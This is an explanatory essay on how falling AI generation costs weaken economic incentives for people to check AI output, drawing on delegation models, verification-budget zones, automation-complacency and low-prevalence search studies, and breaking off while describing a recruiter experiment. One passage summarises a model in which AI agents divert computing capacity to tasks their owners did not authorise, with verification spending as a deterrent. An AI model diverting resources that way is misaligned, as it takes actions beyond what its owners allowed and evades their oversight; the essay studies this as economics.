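# How economic incentives reduce human checking of AI output as AI gets cheaper

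## What checking AI output involves and what it costs

AI systems can now draft a consultant's report, a translation, a contract or a piece of software in minutes, often for a few dollars or less. Checking whether the draft is right still takes a person's time, which costs about as much as it did before. Checking was a small part of the total cost when drafts were expensive, but it can now be nearly all of it. Firms, employees and freelancers decide how much time to spend on it while facing price pressure, deadlines and output targets.

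Suppose a consulting firm owes a client a report with 100 factual claims, many of them market figures and citations. *Generation* means producing the report, whether a consultant or an AI model does it. *Verification*, or checking, means finding out whether the report is correct and fit for its purpose before the client uses it, and the *verification cost* is the time, skill and money this takes. If five of the claims are wrong and the checker finds four, the *detection rate* is 80%. The fifth error reaches the client and is called an *escaped error*. If nobody had checked the report, all five errors would have escaped.

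In October 2025 Deloitte Australia apologised for a A$440,000 report to the federal government that contained multiple AI-generated errors. Lockey and Gillespie (2025) discuss the case in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, alongside their own global research, in which 66% of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. That figure is a share of employees, not of documents, so it doesn't show how much unchecked work goes out.

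### Four kinds of check

"I checked it" can mean anything from two minutes of skimming to a week of work.

The check that takes the least effort is a plausibility glance. The checker reads the report through and stops at whatever looks odd, such as a market bigger than the national economy or a conclusion that contradicts the summary. This catches obvious errors, but AI models are very good at producing text that looks right. Ma (2026) writes of scientific papers in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, "Plausibility is what generation produces; reliability is what verification has to check." Ma also points out that a glance used to be more informative, because a polished paper implied that somebody had spent weeks on it, and the effort required kept out some of the bad work. AI removes most of that effort, so polish is no longer much evidence of careful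 work.

In a spot check, the checker picks some claims and checks them properly. Suppose that 2 of a report's 100 claims are wrong and the checker picks 10 at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one wrong claim is 1 − (90 × 89)/(100 × 99), or about 19%. With 20 wrong claims, it would be about 90%. In both cases the checker finds 10% of the wrong claims on average, because the sample is a tenth of the report. A sample with no errors is therefore decent evidence that the report doesn't have many, but poor evidence that it has none. As errors in drafts get rarer, the same spot check will more often find none when some remain.

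Tracing claims to their sources means opening every cited document and confirming that it exists and supports the sentence that cites it. This catches invented citations, misread figures and quotations taken out of context. At three minutes a claim, 100 claims take five hours. The checker still doesn't know whether the sources are right, whether the report left out a study that found the opposite, or whether its method suits the client's question. Ma's list of what a full check of a scientific argument involves also includes the harder work of recovering assumptions that the author never stated and judging whether the evidence supports the claim. Each new reader who wants to be sure has to repeat this work, because a finished paper does not record how its argument fits together.

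The last option is to have another analyst redo the work from the client's question and the raw data, then compare the answers. This can expose a bad method or missing evidence, but it costs about as much as writing the report by hand, which uses up whatever the AI saved. It is also not conclusive, since two analysts can make the same mistake.

How many errors people find by redoing an AI's work depends on who they are. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether a statement is true or whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous. They treated the most common answer among three people as a panel's answer. On the questions that Anthropic's model Sonnet got wrong, unaided panels were right 36.7% of the time. The panels answered from scratch rather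 than reviewing Sonnet's answers, so this is not strictly a detection rate. The raters also came from an online pool, and the researchers deliberately chose hard questions. A specialist working in their own field should do better. Still, the panels were far less accurate than the perfect checker that many calculations about AI productivity assume.

Some outputs are much easier to check than others, so a more expensive kind of check does not always give more certainty. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two examples from genetics. One task is to write out the complementary strand of a piece of DNA, which a checker can confirm letter by letter. The other is to find a stretch of DNA that could code for a protein, where a wrong answer can pass several quick tests and fail only when someone scans the whole stretch. Most business reports are closer to the protein task.

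### Why a check is hard to finish

In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, uses the term *verification burden* for the time and mental effort people spend establishing whether AI output is accurate and appropriate. Writers generally know when a draft is done, but Feigh says that checkers have no such signal. They don't know whether a report contains an error, where it might be or what it would look like. After finding one mistake, they still don't know whether there is another. If they find none after an hour, the report may be clean or they may have searched poorly.

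Several things make people less likely to catch and fix errors in AI output. Good and bad AI work tend to read alike, so the text offers few hints about where to look, and readers find easy prose more credible. After finding an error, somebody has to correct it and check the correction, and Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake the more work the fix required. Checking may also be less motivating than writing, because an hour spent finding nothing wrong is harder to show to a manager than an hour's worth of new pages. Feigh compares the task to airport screening, where inspectors miss rare threats more often than common ones.

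Checking works only if the checker can recognise an error, and people often use AI for work they cannot do themselves. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* points out that such a user may not know what a sound contract or analysis looks like, and may not notice that anything has failed. An extra hour of checking does little to help this user, and a real check means hiring someone else.

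### What skipping the check saves

Suppose the consultant's report takes 10 hours to write and 1 hour to check, and an hour of professional time costs $60. One hour is enough for a glance and a spot check, but not for tracing all 100 claims. Writing costs $600 and checking costs $60, so a firm that skips the check saves 9% of the $660 total.

If an AI model writes the report for $1, the total with the $60 check is $61. Skipping the check saves 98% of that total.

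| Cost of the draft | Cost of the check | Total | Saved by skipping the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 (a person, 10 hours) | $60 | $660 | 9% |
| $10 (AI) | $60 | $70 | 86% |
| $1 (AI) | $60 | $61 | 98% |
| $0.10 (AI) | $60 | $60.10 | 99.8% |

The check costs $60 in every row. If the drafts are equally good, a firm that bears all the losses from its own errors and has no competitors has no more reason to skip the check in the bottom row than in the top one. If the hour of checking prevents an expected loss of $500, it is worth paying for no matter how much the draft costs to generate.

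AI drafts make it harder for a firm that checks its reports to compete with one that doesn't. When people wrote the reports, a rival that skipped the check could charge $600 instead of $660, and many clients would pay the extra $60 for a firm they trusted. With AI drafts, the rival can charge as little as $1 against the firm's $61. If clients cannot tell a checked report from an unchecked one, the firm that checks is at a serious disadvantage. Checking also limits how many reports a consultant can deliver. A consultant who spends an hour checking each AI draft can deliver at most 40 reports in a 40-hour week, a limit that doesn't apply to one who checks nothing.

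The 98% saving is an upper bound because real firms have other costs. If meeting the client and preparing the AI's instructions add $100 per report, skipping the check saves 8% with a human writer and 37% with an AI one. That is a much weaker incentive than a 98% saving, but still nearly five times the incentive with a human writer.

Measured times also show how much review limits the gain from AI. *GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on realistic professional tasks and recorded how long experts took to do the tasks and to assess a model's attempt. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of how to measure the time that AI saves, uses these figures to calculate the speedup. An expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft, while OpenAI's GPT-5 produced its draft in about 4.5 minutes, about 90 times as fast as the expert. If an expert reviews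 every draft, the speedup is at most 3.56 times, and an instant draft would raise that only to 3.7. If the expert also has to redo every draft that does not beat their own work, the speedup falls to 1.12 times.

GDPval leaves out the time that people spend reviewing each other's work, although it notes that such review is common. If a human draft also needs 109 minutes of review, skipping the review saves 21% of the total time when a person writes the draft and 96% when GPT-5 does. So the jump in the invented example is about the right size, at least for time. The 109 minutes come from graders in a study, who may well have been more careful than a busy manager. GDPval's calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every unsatisfactory draft, so it leaves out the harm from errors they miss.

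The price of generating AI output is still falling. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a fixed set of tests has dropped about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In an example from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), the cost of answering a hard science question at a fixed level of accuracy fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

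That estimate tracks the cheapest model able to reach a given score, so it probably overstates what a typical customer has saved. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) examined list prices across the whole market from January 2025 to July 2026. Adjusted for quality, the price per token (the small unit of text AI companies charge for) fell by about 40% a year, but the data did not establish any fall in the price of a completed task. This disagreement does not matter much for the decision to check, because most of the change came when the price of a draft fell from $600 to a few dollars. A fall from $10 to 10 cents only raises the share of the total cost saved by skipping the check from 86% to 99.8%.

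In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) formally model the gap between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result, and conclude that it pushes firms to use unverified output. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that Catalini, Hui and Wu see competitive pressure as part of the reason.

### Habit, trust and other people's losses

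People check too little for several reasons, including money, and the evidence often doesn't separate them. *Automation complacency* means monitoring an automated system too little because it usually works. *Automation bias* means following an automated system's advice over other evidence, including when the advice is wrong. For example, a reviewer might leave a cited source unopened out of complacency, or open it, see that it conflicts with the AI's draft, and side with the draft out of bias.

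Shi and colleagues' data show a pattern that looks like automation bias. Some of their panels saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, before answering. On questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own, these panels were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for unaided panels. Overall accuracy was nearly the same (61.7% against 62.5%) because the aided panels did better on questions that Sonnet got right. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the difference. The researchers call the comparison observational, so it does not prove that the assistance caused the difference.

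Complacency and bias can occur without a financial motive, and vice versa. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human approval of each decision as the strongest but slowest form of control, and warns that it degrades into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. A reviewer with 200 documents to approve by Friday may already know that some contain errors. Training that reviewer to distrust AI would do little, because they mainly need fewer documents or a later deadline.

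The reviewer may also not be the one harmed by a missed error. An *externality* is a cost that falls on someone other than the person whose choice causes it. If the consultant saves an hour by skipping a check and the client builds a factory based on a wrong market figure, the client bears the loss, unless a contract or a court shifts it to the consultant. *AI Debt*, an article that likens unvalidated AI output to borrowed money, notes that the person who runs up the debt is often not the one who repays it.

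The arithmetic shows that the incentive to skip checking has grown, but not that people check less. The first question is therefore whether checking falls as generation gets cheaper. Even if it does, quality may not fall, because an unchecked draft from a good model could contain fewer errors than a checked draft from a tired consultant. If quality does fall, it matters who pays for the errors that go uncaught, because a firm that pays for its own has a reason to start checking again.

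## How cheaper AI changes the decision to check

A firm that bears all its own losses has as much reason to check a $1 draft as a $600 one. But the decision to check usually falls to an employee, who doesn't gain and lose the same things as the firm. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this employee mathematically. In the model, the employee knows how often the AI is wrong, cares about getting the task right, and weighs the options correctly, but still checks less than the employer would want, and sometimes doesn't check at all.

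### What a check is worth to the worker

The worker can do a task by hand or delegate it to AI. After delegating, the worker chooses a level of checking effort, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (the most possible). If the check finds an error, the worker discards the AI's output and redoes the task by hand. Compared with delegating and not checking, the worker's gain from checking is:

(1 − p_a)((b_W + l_W)p_w − C_w)φ(s) − C_v(s)

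| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p_a | Chance that the AI's output is correct | 65% |
| b_W | What the worker gains if the task succeeds | 8 |
| l_W | What the worker loses if it fails | 6 |
| p_w | Chance that the worker gets the task right by hand | 75% |
| C_w | Cost to the worker of doing the task by hand | 2.5 |
| φ(s) | Detection rate at checking effort s | 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) |
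| C_v(s) | Cost to the worker of checking effort s | s |
| α | The worker's checking skill | between 0 and 1 |

When the worker catches an error, redoing the task turns the failure into a success 75% of the time. Each such success is worth 14 to the worker, who gains 8 and avoids losing 6. The average benefit is 14 × 0.75 = 10.5, and redoing the task costs 2.5, so catching an error is worth 8 on average. But the AI makes an error in only 35% of tasks, and the check finds only a fraction φ(s) of those errors. The last term subtracts the effort of checking, which the worker spends whether or not the AI made an error.

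This expression doesn't include the price of the AI, because the draft has already been paid for by the time the worker decides whether to check it. So if cheaper AI reduces checking, it must do so indirectly.

### When checking pays

Huang and colleagues chose the numbers in the table as an illustration, except for the C_w value of 2.5, which is the midpoint of the range they used, 0 to 5. The units are arbitrary.

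Checking has diminishing returns in the model, so a worker for whom the first bit of effort isn't worthwhile doesn't check at all. Near zero effort, the detection rate rises by 2α per unit of effort, where α is the worker's skill. The first bit of checking therefore returns 0.35 × 8 × 2α = 5.6α per unit and costs 1, so it is worthwhile only if α is above 1/5.6, or about 0.18. A worker at that threshold would find 26% of the AI's errors at full effort, so anyone who would find fewer than that doesn't check.

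If the AI is right 95% of the time, the return falls to 0.05 × 8 × 2α = 0.8α, and checking is worthwhile only for a worker with a skill above 1.25. Skill is capped at 1, the level at which full effort finds 67% of errors, so no worker in the model checks a 95% accurate AI.

The employer has more at stake than the worker. It gains 14 from success, loses 12 from failure, and counts only 30% of the worker's effort as a cost to itself. With the 95% accurate AI, its return on the first bit of checking is 0.05 × (26 × 0.75 − 0.3 × 2.5) × 2α = 1.875α per unit, against a cost of 0.3, so it would want the worker to check if the worker's skill is 0.16 or higher. With the 65% accurate AI, that threshold falls to about 0.02. A worker with a skill of 0.5 would start checking the 95% accurate AI only if the worker's own combined gain and loss rose from 14 to more than 30.

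The lack of checking matters much less in the 95% case. If a worker with a skill of 0.5 checked as hard as the employer would like, the success rate would rise only from 95% to 96.6%, and the employer's payoff from 12.7 to about 12.9. Even without checking, the employer's payoff is well above the 6.75 it gets from a task done by hand.

A worker with a skill of 0.1 can raise their payoff from 2.0 to 3.1 (if the AI is free) by delegating to the 65% accurate AI without checking. But the employer's payoff then falls from 6.75 to 4.9, because the task succeeds 65% of the time instead of 75%.

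### How the price of AI gets in anyway

The AI's price, C_a, does affect whether the worker delegates. Delegating without checking gains the worker C_w − C_a − (b_W + l_W)(p_w − p_a), which is 1.1 − C_a in the example with the 65% accurate AI. The worker with a skill of 0.1 does the task by hand if the AI costs 1.2, but delegates without checking if the price falls to 1.0.

For a worker with a skill of 0.5, checking adds about 0.45 to the gain from delegating, so this worker already delegates when the AI costs 1.5. The worker then checks at about two-thirds of full effort, and the task succeeds 75.6% of the time, slightly more often than when done by hand. Further price cuts don't change how hard this worker checks. As AI gets cheaper, some of the people who start delegating check well and others don't check at all, so the harm depends on how many of each a firm employs.

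Cheaper drafts also mean more drafts, which the model leaves out because it covers one worker and one task. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a model of how AI changes the demand for labour, includes this effect. Suppose that software can do 20% of the checking at any volume, and that people have time to check half of the rest. The checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. If the volume of output doubles and the number of checkers doesn't change, the share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%. If software can do all the checking, the share stays at 100%. Assuming that firms don't hire more checkers is reasonable for a few months but less so for several years.

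Better AI may not reduce the work of checking. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes limiting how much AI output enters review, notes that greater accuracy lowers the error rate but can increase the volume that people submit. If the share of flawed documents falls from 5% to 3% while the number of documents rises from 100 to 200, the number of flawed ones rises from 5 to 6. In the model in *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026), passing a check is also weaker evidence that a document is sound when the document is longer but checking time is the same, especially when errors are rare.

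Cheap AI may also make the checker's time more valuable. If a worker could produce several more paid reports in the hour it takes to check one, checking means giving up those fees. If the worker's time becomes worth 50% more, both checking and redoing the task cost more, and the skill needed to make checking worthwhile rises from 0.18 to 0.32.

But if everyone has the same AI, competition will probably push down the fee for each report, which makes an hour spent producing more of them worth less than it first appears. Lower fees also reduce what the worker gains from each success, which discourages checking. If b_W falls from 8 to 6 and nothing else changes, the required skill rises from 0.18 to 0.22. I expect the size of these effects to vary a lot between markets, and the models don't determine it. Output targets can have a similar effect to a higher value of time, since time spent checking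 doesn't count towards the target.

### Why behaviour can switch suddenly

In the model, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks delegated, so each delegated task of the same kind changes the payoff by the same amount. As soon as that change becomes positive, the worker switches from delegating none of these tasks to delegating all of them.

A worker who is slightly better at checking can end up doing slightly worse work. Suppose a fast worker, whose cost of doing a task by hand is 1 rather than 2.5, has a free AI that is right 65% of the time. At a checking skill of 0.35, this worker does everything by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. At 0.36, the worker delegates everything, checks at 76% of full effort, and succeeds 74.3% of the time. The small gain in checking skill makes the worker prefer to use AI, even though the checked output is still not quite as good as work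 done by hand.

Among workers who already delegate, checking effort rises gradually from zero as their skill passes 0.18. Huang and colleagues also show that delegation changes gradually instead of jumping if delegating a larger share of the work gets progressively more awkward for the worker. Averaging over tasks of different difficulty smooths the change further, so a firm with a varied workload might see only a slow shift. The conflict between worker and employer persists in both versions.

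Workers can skip checking without automation complacency or automation bias. The worker with a skill of 0.1 knows that the AI gets 35% of tasks wrong and still has no reason to check. Larger personal stakes, checks that take less effort, or better checking skill could change that decision. One way to tell this worker from a complacent one is to raise the stakes and see whether checking increases.

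### Which tasks firms can afford to check

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Catalini, Hui and Wu, models how the costs of generating and checking change over time across a whole economy. It defines the cost to automate a task as the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge, so doubling computing power halves the cost.

The cost to verify is the checker's wage multiplied by the time it takes to find out whether the output is good, divided by the checker's experience. A compiler reveals some coding errors within milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to show. Catalini, Hui and Wu count the whole wait as a cost, even if the checker spends only an hour reading, because someone remains responsible for the outcome until it is known. The cost to verify therefore covers more than the checker's working hours and includes something like the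 price of insuring the result.

Experts build up experience over a career, so the cost of expert checking falls much more slowly than the cost of computing, if it falls at all. Hiring more experienced experts may not lower it. If an expert with twice the experience checks twice as fast but charges 2.8 times as much per hour, the check costs about 40% more.

In the model, firms use AI for a task when it costs less than the human wage. They can afford to check the result when checking costs less than their *verification budget*, the most they are willing to spend on checking. These two conditions divide work into four zones. Catalini, Hui and Wu named the zones, and the examples are only illustrative.

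| Zone | Is AI cheaper than a person? | Is the check within budget? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Code with thorough automatic tests |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | A ten-year market forecast |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a boiler |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Deciding whether two companies should merge |

Catalini, Hui and Wu define the *verifiable share* as the fraction of tasks in the safe industrial zone. But when they calculate the harm from unchecked work, they use the term for a fraction of the tasks that AI does. The difference matters when working out how cheaper AI affects checking.

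Suppose an economy has ten tasks of equal size: three in the safe industrial zone, three in runaway risk, two in human artisan and two in pure tacit. AI does the six tasks in the first two zones, and firms can afford to check the three safe industrial ones, or 50% of what AI does. If AI becomes cheap enough to take over the two pure tacit tasks as well, firms can still check only three tasks, now out of eight, or 38%. If AI takes over the two artisan tasks instead, firms can check five out of eight, or 63%. If it takes over all ten tasks, firms can check five, or 50%.

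A fall in the price of AI doesn't by itself reduce the share of AI work that firms can afford to check. The share falls if the newly automated tasks are harder to check than the old ones, or if checking becomes more expensive. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect both. They argue that AI will move on to longer tasks with higher stakes, and that automating routine work will leave fewer people with the experience to check AI's work. Their forecast seems plausible to me for much professional work, but the cost formulas don't establish it.

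The amount of unchecked work can grow even when the share doesn't. In the example, it rises from three tasks to five when AI does all the tasks.

### Why a firm might use work it can't afford to check

A firm in the runaway risk zone can save money by using AI output without checking it, as long as other people bear enough of the losses. Suppose a $60 check on a report would prevent an expected loss of $100, and the firm would bear 30% of that loss. Checking would cost the firm $60 and save it only $30, so it skips the check. Its clients and others then bear the remaining $70 of expected loss. Counting everyone's losses, the check would have saved $40 more than it cost. The firm would check only if it bore more than 60% of the loss.

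Catalini, Hui and Wu call the resulting harm a "Trojan Horse" externality because the output looks useful and passes the available tests but doesn't do what people wanted. They calculate the harm by multiplying the amount of AI labour in use, the share that nobody can reliably verify, and the degree to which the AI's work departs from human intent. If AI labour doubles and the other two factors stay the same, the harm doubles.

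In their model, firms also have a reason to check more. A firm that uses more AI takes on more liability, so its best verification budget rises, provided it pays for at least some of the harm. If it pays for none, the budget falls to the minimum. Even firms that face some liability may underspend, because the tools and safety knowledge their checking produces also help their competitors. Price competition from firms that skip the check adds to the pressure to underspend.

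Firms can also respond to expensive checks by not using AI. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models an employer who pays to verify which AI model a worker used. A small verification cost doesn't change the contract the employer offers, but a large enough cost stops the employer from offering any contract for using that model. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) similarly proposes that high verification costs weaken the move towards buying work assembled by AI agents, since customers can't use output they can't defend. These theoretical arguments suggest that the runaway risk zone will be smaller where buyers demand evidence and larger where a firm can sell or use the output without it.

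Spending more on verification doesn't necessarily make people better off. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents may divert computing capacity to tasks their owners didn't authorise. Verification in this model makes diversion less attractive to the agent, which is different from checking a finished report. When every firm spends more on verification, AI does more useful work, firms compete harder for workers and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which partly undoes the reduction in diversion. Pinter finds that extra verification spending doesn't necessarily raise human welfare if AI capacity stays the same, but a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can.

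### How well the assumptions hold

The claim that human biology limits checking is too strong as a general rule, because software can already do some checks. Catalini, Hui and Wu themselves allow for tools that reveal errors sooner. Document design can also make checking easier. Ma notes that even a small improvement in how an author lays out an argument saves effort for every later checker.

*VEX-Bench* (2026), a test of how hard AI-written misinformation is to verify, also includes costs for AI checkers. The cheapest models wrote an article for about 0.1 cents. Fact-checking one with an AI agent cost over 20 cents, estimated from the prices of web searches and model use. That is more than 100 times the cost of writing it, but very little compared with the cost of an hour of professional time. These figures don't include how many errors the agent missed, and Catalini, Hui and Wu warn that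 AI checkers may share the blind spots of the AI they check. The human limit probably does apply where a check needs judgment that software can't supply, but nobody in this literature has measured how much work needs such checks.

The worker in the first model knows that the AI is right 65% of the time. Real workers have to guess, and a worker who never checks gets little evidence to correct the guess. If the worker believes the figure is 70%, the skill needed for checking to be worthwhile rises from 0.18 to 0.21, and delegating also looks more attractive. If the worker believes it is 95%, checking stops and 35% of tasks fail. The main model of Huang and colleagues makes the useful simplification that workers judge the AI without bias. When they add bias, they find that overestimating the AI increases the range of workers whose use of it harms the employer, while underestimating it reduces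 both the harm and the gains.

To use either model, someone has to estimate the harm from an error in dollars. This is easy enough for a mistranslated product description that leads to a refund, but much harder for a rare disaster. An expected loss of $500 could be a certain loss of $500 or a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $50 million, and a firm will have almost no data on the second. The employee who skipped the check can't lose anything like $50 million, and may have changed jobs by the time anyone discovers the error.

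The models show the conditions under which rational people could check too little, but not how often this happens. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a working paper, doesn't estimate the size of its four zones or the harm from unchecked work, and only sketches its treatment of verification budgets. The skill thresholds of 0.18, 1.25 and 0.16 come from numbers that Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi picked to make the effects visible.

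Huang and colleagues applied their model to data from a radiology experiment from 2023 or earlier, in which 33 clinicians read X-rays with and without AI. They analyzed 38 cases for one clinician, counting a case as correct only if the answers on all 14 possible conditions matched those of experts. The clinician got 44.7% of cases right alone and 39.5% with AI, while the AI alone got 36.8% right. From this they inferred that the clinician caught 9.3% of the AI's errors.

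They present the exercise as an illustration, and it can't test the theory. They inferred how much the clinician cared about success by assuming that the clinician had chosen the best level of checking effort, which is what a test would need to establish. They also left out cases in which the clinician seemed to overrule a correct AI, because the model doesn't allow for that mistake. With the values they inferred, the model implies that this clinician should have read the X-rays without the AI.

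## Why more reliable AI gets less scrutiny

In the model by Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, a worker who checks a 65% accurate AI may have no reason to check a 95% accurate one. Psychologists who studied cockpit automation in the 1990s saw people pay less attention to machines that usually worked, and researchers have since disagreed about whether doing so is a mistake.

### Monitoring a machine that usually works

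In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either low or high, for some participants and alternated between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

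After about 20 minutes, people monitoring automation with constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than people monitoring automation whose reliability changed. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not reliability changed.

This compares constant reliability with changing reliability, so it doesn't directly show that a 99% reliable system gets less scrutiny than a 90% reliable one. It is better evidence that people relax when a machine behaves the same way for a while and they have other things to do, as in a lot of office work with AI.

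*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research that followed and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring for attention. Both complacency and automation bias affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice didn't remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey see the two as overlapping results of how people allocate attention.

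### When looking less is the right choice

If attention is limited, people should give less of it to machines that rarely fail. Moray and Inagaki made this point in 2000 when they objected to calling such behaviour complacent. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they argue that the label blames the operator for missing signals when the fault may lie in the system's design.

Suppose checking a draft costs $60 and always finds any error, and each error caught saves $1,000. If 10% of drafts contain an error, a check saves $100 on average, which is more than it costs. If only 1% do, a check saves just $10 on average, so skipping it is the best use of the checker's time, even though every error then gets through.

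Someone who checks exactly as often as they should will still miss some errors, so a missed error is not evidence of complacency. To demonstrate complacency, an experiment has to show that people checked less often than they should have, given what they knew. The researcher has to calculate the best rate of checking from how often the system fails, how much harm a missed error does and how valuable the competing work is. The researcher also has to record how often people actually checked, for example with an eye tracker or a log of which sources they opened.

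The 1993 experiment compared groups of participants with each other, not with a calculated best rate of checking. Its single-task result fits both explanations, because people with nothing else to do had more attention to spare and also gave up nothing by looking. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) reproduced the basic effect and the effect of changing reliability in a simple simulated neural network. This suggests that ordinary learning from experience could produce both effects without people deliberately weighing what they would give up by checking.

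Experience is a poor guide to how often an AI makes rare errors. An AI that gets 10% of drafts wrong would produce 30 correct drafts in a row only about 4% of the time, so a clean run of 30 is good evidence that the AI is better than that. But an AI with a 1% error rate would produce such a run 74% of the time, and one with a 0.1% error rate would do so 97% of the time. A checker who has seen 30 good drafts can't tell those two apart, even though the best amount of checking may be very different for each.

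In a 2012 paper described by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones proposed replacing the word "complacency" with two more precise explanations, that the person didn't perceive the risk or that they perceived it and accepted it. Rail investigators later used this approach to study near misses on the tracks. In one, near Doncaster in 2015, a team had walked back safely from a work site with trains still running, so after lunch they assumed they could do it again. One safe walk gave them almost no evidence about the chance of being hit by a train. This looks like a failure to perceive the risk, and better information would have helped more than a warning about carelessness.

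### Rare errors are harder to find

Even people who check may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task from Wolfe and colleagues (2005), the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target was cut from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

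*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) describes the usual explanation for why people miss rare targets. When targets are rare, people demand stronger evidence before reporting one and stop searching sooner, so they miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms. Some of this is sensible. When screening bags, for example, an ambiguous shape is less likely to be a gun if almost no bags contain guns. But it stops being sensible when missing a gun is far worse than searching a bag unnecessarily.

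Other explanations depend less on choice. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) attributes the misses to searchers' minds wandering more often when targets are rare. Some misses are hasty key presses, which people can catch if the experiment lets them correct their last answer. The effect may therefore be smaller in jobs where people can go back than it is in the laboratory.

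*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven ways Wolfe and colleagues later tried to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Having two people search together didn't help, and neither did forcing people to respond more slowly. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and this also raised false alarms. More recently, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that planting targets helped mainly with the kinds of target the experimenters had planted.

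In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets faster and more accurately under an unequal reward scheme than under an equal one, but how often a target appeared still mattered more than the reward. Financial incentives therefore help somewhat, but probably not enough to remove the problem.

One kind of error can be rare even when errors in general are common. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied searches in a mobile game about airport scanning, which supplied about 200 million trials according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players were especially likely to miss items that almost never appeared. If the same is true of AI drafts, a reviewer who finds clumsy sentences every day could still be likely to miss an invented figure if such figures turn up only once a year. This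 is an extrapolation, because finding an invented figure requires reading a source, while the players only had to recognise an object in a picture.

### How much doubt makes people work

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a working paper from 2022, starts from the rational explanation and asks whether a better AI can lead to worse decisions. In his model, a recruiter has to decide whether a candidate is good. The AI gives each candidate a score, s, between 0 and 1, and good candidates tend to get higher scores. If half of all candidates are good, the chance that a candidate with score s is good is:

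s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1))

Here a is the AI's precision. At a = 1 the score is useless, and as a grows the score gets closer to the truth. A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, who can either follow the AI without effort or spend effort C to find out the right answer for certain. Effort is worthwhile only if the chance that the candidate is good, given the AI's score, lies between C and 1 − C. Outside that range, the recruiter is already so likely to be right that the expected gain from checking is less than C.

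The following table applies the model with C = 0.1. The values are only illustrative.

| AI's accuracy alone | Candidates the recruiter examines | Wrong decisions | Recruiter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% | 0.90 |
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% | 0.91 |
| 87.5% | 41% | 1.6% | 0.94 |
| 96.9% | 10% | 0.7% | 0.98 |

Replacing the 75% accurate AI with the 87.5% accurate one raises wrong decisions by more than half, because the recruiter stops examining candidates the AI is fairly confident about. A much more accurate AI brings wrong decisions down again.

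The recruiter's payoff rises in every row, so the recruiter is right to want the better AI, but the employer might not be. If the employer also counts the recruiter's effort as a loss, it should prefer the 75% accurate AI to the more accurate one only if it loses more than seven times as much as the recruiter from a wrong decision. If it cares only about accuracy, it should prefer the 75% accurate AI however large that loss is.

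These results rely on the assumption that effort always reveals the truth, which is why a recruiter with a useless AI makes no mistakes. Dell'Acqua made this assumption for simplicity and expects the basic conflict to remain without it. The assumption also makes distrust of AI look better than it is, because a recruiter in the model who underestimates the AI does extra work but never overrules a correct recommendation.

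### What the recruiters did

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to review 44 résumés each and pick the candidates whose maths was strong enough for a software job. He built the résumés from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew which candidates qualified. The recruiters earned their normal hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

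He randomly assigned each recruiter no AI, a "bad" AI that was right about 75% of the time, a "good" one that was right about 85% of the time, or a "perfect" one that reported the true answer. He told those with an AI roughly how accurate it was. Everyone assessed four résumés without AI, and those with an AI then practised with it on eight more. They got feedback on all 12. The results cover the remaining 32 résumés and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

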